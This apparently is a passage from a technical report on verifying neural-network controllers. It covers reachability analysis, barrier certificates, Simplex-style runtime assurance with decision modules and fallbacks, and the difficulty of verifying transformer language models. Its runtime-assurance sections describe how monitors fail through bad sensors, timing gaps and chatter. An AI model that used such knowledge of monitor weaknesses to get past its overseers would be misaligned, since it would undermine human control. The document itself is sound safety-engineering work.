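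Some factors in a hybrid zonotope can only be −1 or 1, so one object can hold many separate pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lets the user trade exactness for a simpler set by choosing how many neurons to represent exactly. The method was tested on two connected carts with four state variables and networks totalling 12 neurons. The exact set after five steps needed nine two-valued factors, and allowing only two gave a larger set that was still sound. The plant in this test was a small network trained to imitate the carts, so the exact result applies to that network rather than to the carts.

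A tool can also treat several steps as one optimisation problem and draw a box only at the end. For the rotating square, combining eight steps would give the exact answer. The problem grows with each added step, so tools usually combine a few steps at a time.

### Backward reachability and the safety value

Forward analysis tests a given controller from given starting states. Backward analysis can answer a more general question: from which states can any controller still avoid failure? Let *l*(*s*) be the distance from state *s* to the failure set, counted as negative inside it. The safety value of *s* is

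*V*(*s*) = max over policies of [min over time of *l*(*s*(*t*))], with *s*(0) = *s*.

For each policy, the minimum finds the moment when the system comes closest to failure. The maximum then selects the policy whose closest approach is farthest from failure. The safe set contains the states with *V*(*s*) ≥ 0, from which some policy can avoid failure for ever.

Nobody has to try every policy, because the value satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of its possible successors:

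*V*(*s*) = min{ *l*(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }.

The closest approach happens either now or later. If it happens later, the best action now is the one that leads to the successor with the highest value.

A car driving towards a wall shows the difference between distance and value. It travels at *v* metres per second, can brake at up to 5 m/s² and can't steer. Full braking stops it after *v*²/(2 × 5) metres, so at a distance *d* from the wall,

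*V* = *d* − *v*²/10.

At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 400/10 = 40 metres. If the car is any closer than that, it will hit the wall whatever the controller does. At 30 metres, *l* is 30, but *V* is −10, because the car needs 10 more metres to stop.

At 60 metres and 20 m/s, *V* is 20. If the car brakes fully for one second, it travels 17.5 metres and slows to 15 m/s. *V* is then 42.5 − 22.5 = 20, so full braking preserves the margin. If the car coasts for that second instead, it is 40 metres away, still moving at 20 m/s, and *V* falls to 0. It can still stop, but only by braking fully right away.

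Most plants have no such formula, so a computer has to approximate *V* on a grid of states. It sets *V* = *l* everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Up to the error of the grid, the values after *k* rounds are correct for the next *k* steps, and once they stop changing they are correct for all future steps. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million grid points, and six need about a trillion.

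A disturbance, such as wind, adds a minimum inside the maximum, because the controller picks the best action and the disturbance then does the most harm. To test an existing controller, the analyst drops the maximum, because the controller has already fixed the action. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this method to controllers that act on inaccurate estimates of their own position. It treats the error in the estimated state as an adversary and solves the continuous-time version of the equation, called a Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

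Their first case is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, steering by a camera on its wing. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. The analysis proves that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays within 10 metres of it for 20 seconds, as long as the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68 percent of its errors on a set of test images. The controller fails when the bounds are widened to cover 99.7 percent. Lin and colleagues then found other steering settings that remain safe with the wider bounds.

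Their second case is a lunar rover that loses track of its position while its headlights are off. They also tested the rover's original planner with 10,000 random trajectories from each grid state, but these trajectories missed many unsafe states that the value function revealed. Worst-case errors push the rover in the wrong direction step after step, which random errors rarely do.

In a simpler rover test, Lin and colleagues also measured the wrapping effect. They compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that uses star sets for the network and zonotopes for the plant but, in its documented procedure, puts a box around the result at every step. The set of states that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the value function took under 30 seconds on one GPU.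 However, the value function is interpolated between grid points, so a strict proof would also have to bound the interpolation error.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without computing any trajectories. It is a function *h* of the state that is negative throughout the failure set and satisfies

*h*(*x*(*t*+1)) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(*x*(*t*))

for every state with *h* ≥ 0, where *γ* is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. If *h* starts at zero or above, it is at least (1 − *γ*) times its old value after one step, which is again zero or above. The same argument applies to the next step and to every later one, so after *t* steps *h* is at least (1 − *γ*)*ᵗ* times its starting value. It never becomes negative, and the system never enters the failure set. One inequality about a single step therefore covers an unlimited time, whereas forward reachability has to compute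 a new set for each step.

For the car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10 is a barrier certificate if the controller brakes hard enough. *γ* determines how quickly the controller may use up its margin. At 60 metres and 20 m/s, *h* is 20. With *γ* = 0.5, it must be at least 10 one second later. Coasting would bring it to 0, which is too low, but braking at 2.4 m/s² is enough. The car can approach the wall, but it has to brake earlier and more gently than if it waited until the last moment.

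The condition is also easy to check with a network verifier. The verifier has to show that every state *x* in a box satisfies either *h*(*x*) < 0 or *h*(*f*(*x*, *π*(*x*))) − (1 − *γ*)*h*(*x*) ≥ 0. This is a claim about the output of one function, and α,β-CROWN can prove it by bounding the function and splitting the box. The box must contain every state with *h* ≥ 0. Otherwise the system could leave the box while *h* was still positive.

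For systems that move in discrete steps, Li and colleagues give a closely related condition that also proves stability. It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity *E* that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and shrinks by at least a fraction *κ* at each step. If *E* starts below some level *ρ*, it stays below *ρ*, and *h* = *ρ* − *E* satisfies the barrier condition with *γ* = *κ*. They also show that if a disturbance can add at most *δ* to *E* in one step, *E* still never exceeds *ρ* provided that *δ* ≤ *κρ*, because at that level each step removes at least as much energy as the disturbance can add.

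The difficult part is finding *h*. The region where *h* is zero or positive has to lie inside the safe set, and a poor choice may cover only a small part of that set or fail the condition. Failing to find a valid *h* doesn't show whether the controller is safe. Engineers often train a second network to serve as *h* or *E*, usually together with the controller. One method searches for states that break the condition and adds them to the training data. Another trains directly on the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues report that for a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, training on the bounds produced a model five times faster to verify.

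### Dimensions and run times

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines forward and backward analysis. The program computes forward sets from the starting states for at least three quarters of the steps, and backward sets from the failure states for the rest. The system is safe if no forward set overlaps the failure set and the last forward set doesn't overlap any backward set. Each analysis covers fewer steps, so its errors have less time to grow.

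| System | State variables | Time covered | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft (Lin and colleagues) | 3 | 20 seconds | Up to 2 seconds |
| Lunar rover (Lin and colleagues) | 3, plus time | 5 seconds | About 30 minutes |
| Cart with a rotating weight (FABRIC) | 4 | 2 seconds | 6–9 seconds |
| Simplified car (FABRIC) | 4 | 10 seconds | 4–7 minutes |
| Rotating aircraft (FABRIC) | 6 | 1 second | 58–70 minutes |

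The FABRIC times are for proving that the system avoids its failure set, with three network sizes per system. Forward analysis alone took 2 to 3 seconds for the cart, 19 to 49 minutes for the car and 97 to 120 minutes for the aircraft. So the combination saves time only on the harder problems, and not on all of those. A single forward run also shows whether the system reaches its goal, which FABRIC has to prove separately. When proving both properties, FABRIC was two to nearly four times faster than forward analysis alone on the car but took about twice as long on the aircraft.

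Network size affected these times less than the plant did. Quadrupling the number of neurons per layer raised FABRIC's time by 40 percent for the car and 5 percent for the aircraft. The starting sets are very small. The car starts in a square 0.05 units wide, in a region 24 units wide, and its heading varies by 0.01 radians. Covering the whole region would take an enormous number of such proofs, or much larger starting sets with much larger errors.

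The annual competition for closed-loop tools, ARCH-COMP, uses problems of similar size. In 2026, four tools took part, with 12 benchmarks carried over from the year before. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a friendly competition that surveys the tools without ranking them. One benchmark is an adaptive cruise control with six state variables and a network of five layers of 20 neurons. The tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for five seconds after the car ahead brakes suddenly. Another is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises climbs and descents. It has nine networks, each with only three inputs.

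The four tools show how much engineers now mix methods. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach uses zonotopes and Taylor models. CORA first simulates random runs to look for a violation, then uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides. immrax treats the controller as reacting continuously, although the benchmark controllers update only at fixed intervals. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that this is a different interpretation of the benchmarks, so immrax's proofs apply to a slightly different system.

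### What every such proof assumes

Whether any of these methods could work for a language-model agent depends on four assumptions that they all share.

The first assumption is that the dynamics are known. The car's 40-metre stopping distance depends on brakes that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 80 metres. A car at 60 metres would then be 20 metres short of the room it needs to stop, although the calculation gives it a 20-metre margin. Checking the proof more carefully would not reveal this, because the error is in *f*. Engineers can allow for a range of braking strengths only if they know the range.

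A proof also requires bounds on disturbances. The proof for the taxiing aircraft holds only while the camera's errors stay within limits taken from test images, and fog or a newly painted runway could push the errors past those limits. The ACAS Xu analysis covers only intruders that never turn. Wider bounds make a proof more realistic but harder to obtain, and no controller is safe if the bounds are wide enough.

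The state must have few dimensions. Grid methods become impractical at around six variables. Set-based methods avoid the grid, but they still took about an hour to compute one second of the six-variable aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran could handle the larger ACAS Xu problem because the motion is linear during each turn and only five rounded quantities affect the advisory.

Finally, someone must define the failure set precisely enough for a computer to decide whether a state belongs to it. For the two aircraft, failure means being less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation. For the taxiing aircraft, it means being 10 metres or more from the centreline. The proof does not cover harms outside the definition. The braking car's failure set includes only collisions with the wall ahead, so its controller can be proved safe and still brake so hard that the car behind hits it.

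## How does runtime assurance protect a system from an unverified controller?

A closed-loop proof covers one controller, so engineers have to repeat it whenever they retrain the network. Runtime assurance avoids this because engineers only have to verify the monitor and the fallback controller, not the learned controller.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, though not for neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to replace control software without stopping production. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote, but this doesn't help with upgrades. An improved version has no effect while it runs on a minority of the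 computers, and once it runs on a majority, any bug in it can determine the output.

Sha and colleagues instead paired each new program with a trusted controller that could take over from it. They demonstrated this with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could put any bug they liked into the control program while it ran. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

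The architecture has three parts:

- The unverified controller proposes an action in every cycle. It can be a neural network, a new program or a person.
- The fallback controller is simple enough to prove safe from a stated set of states, called the recoverable region.
- The decision module checks each proposed action and executes either that action or the fallback's.

The recoverable region is part of the safe set and usually smaller, because it contains only the states from which this particular fallback can avoid failure.

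The safety proof works by induction. Call the recoverable region *R*. Engineers first prove that *R* contains no failure states and that one step of the fallback from any state in *R* leads to a state in *R*. The decision module allows a proposed action only if the next state will also be in *R*, whatever disturbance occurs. Suppose the plant starts a cycle in *R*. If the module allows the proposed action, its check ensures that the next state is in *R*. If the module rejects the action, the fallback acts, and the engineers' proof ensures the same. A plant that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it, so it never fails.

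The argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller chooses its actions, so it still holds after retraining, or if the controller keeps proposing actions the module has rejected. But the module must have accurate information about the current state, predict the next one correctly and decide in time. It must also rule out failures between checks, which Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu proof did not do.

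### When the fallback must take over

Take the car driving towards a wall again, now with a decision module that checks every 0.5 seconds. The car travels at 20 m/s, the unverified controller can accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². If the module lets the unverified controller continue for another cycle, the worst it can do is accelerate the whole time. In that cycle the car covers

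20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 metres.

The fallback must therefore take over if the wall is less than 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres away at a check. At 54.40 metres, the unverified controller can keep control for one more cycle, because even if it accelerates, the car can still stop 5 centimetres from the wall. At 54.30 metres, the fallback brakes immediately. The car needs only 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it stops 14.3 metres short of the wall.

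That distance goes unused because the module prepares for the worst case. If the module could detect that the controller was only commanding the car to coast, and could rely on the car doing so, it would need 10 metres for the cycle and 40 to stop, so it could wait until 50 metres.

For speed *v*, cycle length *T*, worst-case acceleration *a* and braking *b*, the switching distance is

*vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

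The last column of the table gives the highest speed at which the unverified controller can keep control if the car sees only 60 metres ahead and must assume a wall just beyond that.

| Cycle | Worst-case acceleration | Guaranteed braking | Switching distance at 20 m/s | Highest speed with 60 m of vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 42.8 m | 23.8 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 54.35 m | 21.2 m/s |
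| 1 s | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 69.4 m | 18.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 58.9 m | 20.2 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 98.45 m | 15.2 m/s |

Doubling the cycle from 0.5 to 1 second means the car must drive 3 m/s slower. Allowing for a wet road, which halves the braking, lowers its speed by 6 m/s, even on dry roads, unless the module can detect whether the road is wet.

Verification tools over-approximate what the fallback might do, so the region they can prove safe is smaller than the true safe region, and the fallback takes over when it doesn't need to. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, reduce this problem by enlarging the proven region during operation. When the unverified controller would take the system outside that region, their program runs a reachability analysis from the state the system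 would reach. If the fallback is safe from there, the program adds that state, and every state the fallback can reach from it, to the region. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, they ran three unverified controllers for 500 cycles each, and the region grew in the directions that each one explored. The analysis has to finish within the cycle to prevent a handover. If it runs in the background instead, the fallback takes over this time, but the controller can later enter any state that the program has since proved safe.

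### Checking the fallback during operation

For many plants, nobody can prove a fallback safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, get around this by proving one plan at a time. Both controllers can then be unverified. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. A backup controller extends the action into a plan, which ends with a command that the plant can repeat for ever, such as standing still.
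3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plant stays safe throughout, the module executes the first action and stores the rest.
4. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module discards it and executes the next action of the stored plan.

Suppose the car is 62 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the unverified controller always proposes coasting. The plan "coast for half a second, then brake fully" needs 50 metres, so the module accepts it. At 52 metres the module accepts the same plan again. At 42 metres it rejects the plan and follows what remains of the stored one, which is full braking. That needs only 40 metres, so the car stops 2 metres from the wall.

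The safety proof is again by induction. The stored plan is always safe from the current state, because the module replaces it only with another plan that it has checked. Engineers need to supply only one safe plan, for the starting state. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the module never interferes if the unverified controller's actions always leave a safe plan available, the backup controller always finds one, and the module always recognises it as safe. This second result is needed because a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe.

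Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, tested the design on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly straight towards the opposite side. Their backup controller used neural networks from the ACAS Xu prototype, whose advice can lead to collisions even between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and needed smaller detours. With 15 aircraft and 240 state variables, the networks alone failed, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

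The module can handle 240 variables because simulating one plan is much easier than computing reachable sets for every state. But these F-16 simulations leave out wind and sensor errors, and they may be too slow. On a laptop, the simulation of one aircraft ran about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, a module that simulated 15 aircraft one after another could look only about seven seconds ahead in a two-second cycle, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. Parallel computing would help. If the check is still too slow, the aircraft stay safe on the stored plan but may not reach their destinations.

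When there is uncertainty, runtime assurance has to compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system could reach. These sets are quick to compute when the motion is simple. Sheikhi and colleagues needed about two milliseconds to compute them for seven robots with linear motion and 28 state variables, covering either sensor errors or small disturbances.

### Returning control

In the original Simplex design, once the unverified controller was switched off, it stayed off until someone turned it on again. This is safe, but the system may never finish its task. Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can cause rapid switching between the controllers, which engineers call chatter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) warns that chatter can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant for passengers.

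Slower switching can be just as unproductive. Sheikhi and colleagues had up to 16 robots cross a circle. Whenever two robots were in conflict, the module put every robot on the backup plan, which sent them outward. It then let them head inward again, where they came into conflict again. In simulations with 13 or more robots, none reached its target. Sheikhi and colleagues then changed the module to switch robots to the backup plan one at a time until no conflict remained. After that, 94 percent of robots reached their targets in groups of 13, and 59 percent in groups of 16.

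Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, prevent rapid switching between the neural network and its fallback with a second, stricter threshold for returning control. Their simulated rover can brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s in 0.2 metres. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which guarantees the neural network several steps before the next handover.

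Phan and colleagues also retrain the network while the fallback is driving. The network keeps proposing actions, which the program simulates but doesn't execute. Any action that would leave the recoverable region earns a large penalty. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. It reached the target 970 times, compared with 865 before retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, so it still needed the fallback. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

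Phan and colleagues found that the penalty is essential. In another experiment, they trained networks to balance a pendulum and replaced every unrecoverable action with a safe one. Networks that learned only from the safe replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs without the fallback. Networks that were penalized for their own bad proposals did so in none. A fallback can therefore hide a controller's mistakes from training, so the controller never learns to avoid them.

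### Filters and shields

A filter alters the proposed action only as much as safety requires. In every cycle, it solves a small optimisation problem:

choose the action *u* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_proposed‖, subject to the barrier condition.

In the earlier example, the car is at 60 metres and moving at 20 m/s. With *γ* = 0.5, if the unverified controller commands the car to coast for a second, the filter instead brakes at 2.34 m/s², the gentlest braking that satisfies the condition. A Simplex fallback would either brake at 5 m/s² or not brake at all.

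A filter avoids chatter because its corrections grow gradually. Hobbs and colleagues note that filtering takes more computation, and engineers first have to find a barrier certificate. Sheikhi and colleagues add that the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution at some step, or the solver may fail to find one. A stored backup plan would still be available in either case.

Shields suit plants with finitely many states and actions. Engineers write the safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and timing. For example, Maderbacher and colleagues require that whenever the water in the right tank of their system falls below 12 centimetres, it must rise to at least 30 centimetres within 30 time units, although they enforce this rule with a Simplex architecture rather than a shield. To apply such a rule, the program adds to the state any history needed to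 check it, such as the time since the water fell below 12 centimetres.

The program can then compute the shield as if the controller were playing a game against its environment. It marks all failure states. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. Suppose a tank can hold five units of water, and a valve, once opened, stays open for three steps and adds one unit per step. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank contains three units, even though the tank wouldn't overflow until the third step.

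Any action that avoids the marked states is safe, so a shield needs no separate fallback controller. But the program has to go through every state, so a plant with continuous positions and speeds first needs a finite approximation.

### NASA's machine-checked proof

The induction argument is easy to follow, but errors can enter when engineers apply it to a plant that moves continuously and that the module checks only at intervals. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, formalised Simplex in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved a general rule that treats the unverified controller as a black box. The rule uses a safety property *S*, a condition *M* under which the unverified controller may keep control, and a condition *G* from which the fallback is safe. The module checks *M* at least every *τ*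 seconds. Slagel and colleagues show that *S* always holds if an engineer can prove three things:

- At the start, *S* holds, and so does *M* or *G*.
- From any safe state, the unverified controller keeps *S* true until at most *τ* seconds after a check at which *M* held, and *M* or *G* holds when it stops.
- From any state where *G* holds, the fallback keeps *S* true for as long as it runs.

For the car, *G* means the brakes can still stop it in time, and *M* means the car is at least the switching distance from the wall. The second proof needs a limit on the unverified controller, such as a maximum acceleration, because otherwise the car could gain any amount of speed within *τ* seconds.

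Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, apply the rule to drones. In one example, two drones fly towards each other, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. They must stay a distance *D* apart, either lengthwise or sideways. If each flies at up to *V* and the sideways acceleration is *A*, the fallback must take over at

*D* + 2*V*(*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*)).

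With a separation of 50 metres, speeds of 15 m/s and an acceleration of 4 m/s², the sideways move takes 5 seconds. With a check every half second, the fallback must take over when the drones are 215 metres apart.

Working on the proofs revealed requirements that the designers had not written down. In both papers, Slagel and colleagues discovered a limit on the time between checks only while trying to prove an example. The drone paper also adds rules for returning control. For one of these rules, the paper proves that the system can return to a state where the unverified controller may resume, but not that it always will.

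Engineers should take the details from NASA's PVS files rather than from the drone paper. In the paper's example of one drone following another, the printed switching distance shrinks as the time between checks grows, but safety requires the opposite. A machine-checked proof applies only to the definitions the machine checked and to the model of the plant, which in all the examples uses simple equations of motion.

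### Auto GCAS

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. Its unverified controller is the pilot. The system constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path comes too close to the ground, the fallback rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

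Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. Around the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The number of saves has grown slowly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a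 pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the cause of 75 percent of F-16 deaths. The number of saves can't confirm the 98 percent figure without the number of such crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The designers of Auto GCAS listed preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when pilots consider a pull-up needless, a 1995 study had them dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible. Intervening this late suits a pilot who rarely needs help. Auto GCAS contains no neural network, and its record doesn't show how well the design would work with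 a learned controller that came close to the limit on every flight.

### Bad sensors and too little time

A decision module can choose correctly only if its information about the system's state is accurate. It can easily allow for small errors by switching earlier. If the car's distance sensor can be wrong by 2 metres, the module switches at 56.35 metres instead of 54.35. A broken sensor is more dangerous because it can make the fallback cause the crash. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks that its components are still sending signals with plausible values, and it doesn't activate if a supporting system has failed. The pilot then flies without protection, as pilots did before 2014. If the unverified controller were a neural network, the same response would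 leave the aircraft under the control of a network that nobody had proved safe.

The fallback also needs enough time to act. Once a collision is unavoidable, the fallback can at best reduce the damage. Giving it more options is one way to gain time, because a module with several manoeuvres to choose from can wait until only one still works. A related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. The module's computer can also cause a delay, so Sheikhi and colleagues suggest a time limit on every computation and separate hardware for the unverified controllers.

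In some systems, no action can reverse a mistake. Phan and colleagues tested Neural Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The fallback can only switch the pump off, so the decision module has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. The researchers started with a deliberately undertrained network, and the fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs. They retrained the network during those runs, and the fallback did not take over in any of the remaining 9,600.

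## Can the network inside a language model be verified?

Runtime assurance works around a controller that nobody has proved safe. The alternative is to prove something about the controller itself, which for an agent is a language model. Language models are neural networks, so the methods that work on ACAS Xu apply to them in principle. But nearly all language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ReLU networks of the same size.

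### How attention loosens the bounds

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In every layer, components called attention heads then move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value from each token. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the values.

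In a ReLU network, a verifier only has to multiply uncertain quantities by fixed weights, but in attention it has to multiply two uncertain quantities, because the query and the key both depend on the input. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, one entry of the query is 2 + *x*, and the matching entry of the key is 2 − *x*. Their product is 4 − *x*², which lies between 3 and 4. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each entry lies between 1 and 3, so it bounds the product between 1 and 9, a range eight times as wide as the true one. Linear bounds account for how both entries depend on *x*, but even the best ones give a range from 3 to 5.

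When the input range shrinks, intervals overestimate the true range by a larger factor. With *x* between −0.1 and 0.1, the interval is 0.8 wide, 80 times the true width of 0.01. A head in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, adds up 64 such products for every score. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows that methods that bound one operation at a time add up the worst cases, even if no single input could cause them all. On GPT-2 small, a method that treats the whole head as one problem gave tighter bounds than CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

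Ataei also proves that finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard even with only two tokens if the query can vary, but an algorithm can find it quickly if the query is fixed. The softmax is therefore not the main obstacle, although *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) lists both it and the products as reasons transformers are hard to verify. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the softmax's exact worst case from intervals for the scores in about the time it takes to sort them.

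The softmax magnifies errors in the scores. Two tokens with equal scores each get a weight of 50 percent, but if the verifier can establish only that their scores differ by at most 5, each weight could be anywhere from 0.7 to 99.3 percent.

Layer normalisation also makes verification harder. It subtracts the mean from each token's vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. Verification has only a range of possible values for both the result and the standard deviation, and if the standard deviation's lower limit is close to zero, the bound on the quotient becomes very large.

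These errors grow with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured output bounds after two layers of a small transformer. With polynomial zonotopes, the average width was 0.88 when every input value could move by 0.01, and 2,767 when every value could move by 0.1. These widths fell to 0.49 and 8.9 when the calculation also used the facts that softmax weights add up to 1 and that a normalised vector has a fixed length.

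### Text and generation

Text can't change by tiny amounts the way an image can, so verifiers usually check a box around each token's embedding, although most points in the box correspond to no text. The boxes that Zhang and colleagues used for pretrained models extend only 3 to 7 percent of the way to the nearest other token, so their certificates don't cover changing even one word. Checking every real text instead is impractical, because GPT-2's 50,257 tokens make about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

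A language model also runs in a closed loop, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about one token therefore covers only one step of that loop, just as φ3 covers only one advisory. Unlike ACAS Xu, the model usually samples its next token from a probability distribution, so the number of possible texts multiplies at every step.

### The largest results

The first row of this table comes from the 2026 verification competition and the others from Zhang and colleagues. A head's "top token" is the token it gives the most weight.

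| Network | Parameters in the full model | Allowed change in each input value | Result | Time per case | Strict proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1 step out of 255 | Same label for 123 of 200 images | Up to 100 s | Yes |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 124 million | 0.001 | Same top token in 70% of cases | 5 s | Yes |
| BERT-tiny, whole network | 4.4 million | 0.002 | Same sentiment label in 95% of cases | 0.7 s | No |
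| GPT-2 small, whole network | 124 million | 0.002 | Same next token in 40% of cases | 18 s | No |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 355 million | 0.0005 | Same top token in 41% of cases | 2,700 s | No |

The α,β-CROWN team gave the vision transformers only two and three layers, and made them narrow, because transformers are so hard to verify. It also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. The networks label only about 60 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The team removed pictures that were easy to verify and most of those with known counterexamples, so the 123 proofs don't show how often verification succeeds on ordinary pictures.

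The last three results rest partly on sampling, so they are not strict proofs. For layers after the first, the method replaces the preceding layers with a linear approximation and needs a limit on the approximation's error. Zhang and colleagues estimate this limit from 30 sampled points and add a safety factor. They call the results sound because a guaranteed limit also exists, but the reported certificates don't use it. On a small four-layer model, the guaranteed limit was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one, so the method would probably certify far fewer cases with it. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 trials.

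Verification time rises steeply with model size. GPT-2 medium has about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, but its second-layer test took over 120 times as long, even though the boxes were half as wide. These tests used inputs of only eight tokens, while an agent's context can contain hundreds of thousands. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. Verification may still reach larger models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper on progress towards a set representation for large GPT models.

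Long contexts are easier to handle in state-space models, an alternative to transformers that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each token updates a state variable *h* to *ah* + *u*, where *a* lies between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.9 and each token adds an uncertainty of 0.01, the total uncertainty can never exceed

0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1,

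however long the text is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, use this idea to certify small models for any number of repetitions of a perturbed passage. Their certificate for arbitrary contexts over a set of tokens was informative mainly when the set contained one token. A transformer gives its attention heads access to every earlier token, so its uncertainty doesn't fade in this way.

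### Inputs and properties that nobody can write down

A property like φ3 for the cloud-server agent would have to cover the set of all texts the agent might read when nobody has approved a deletion. No list of numerical ranges describes that set, and faster verifiers would not solve this more basic problem.

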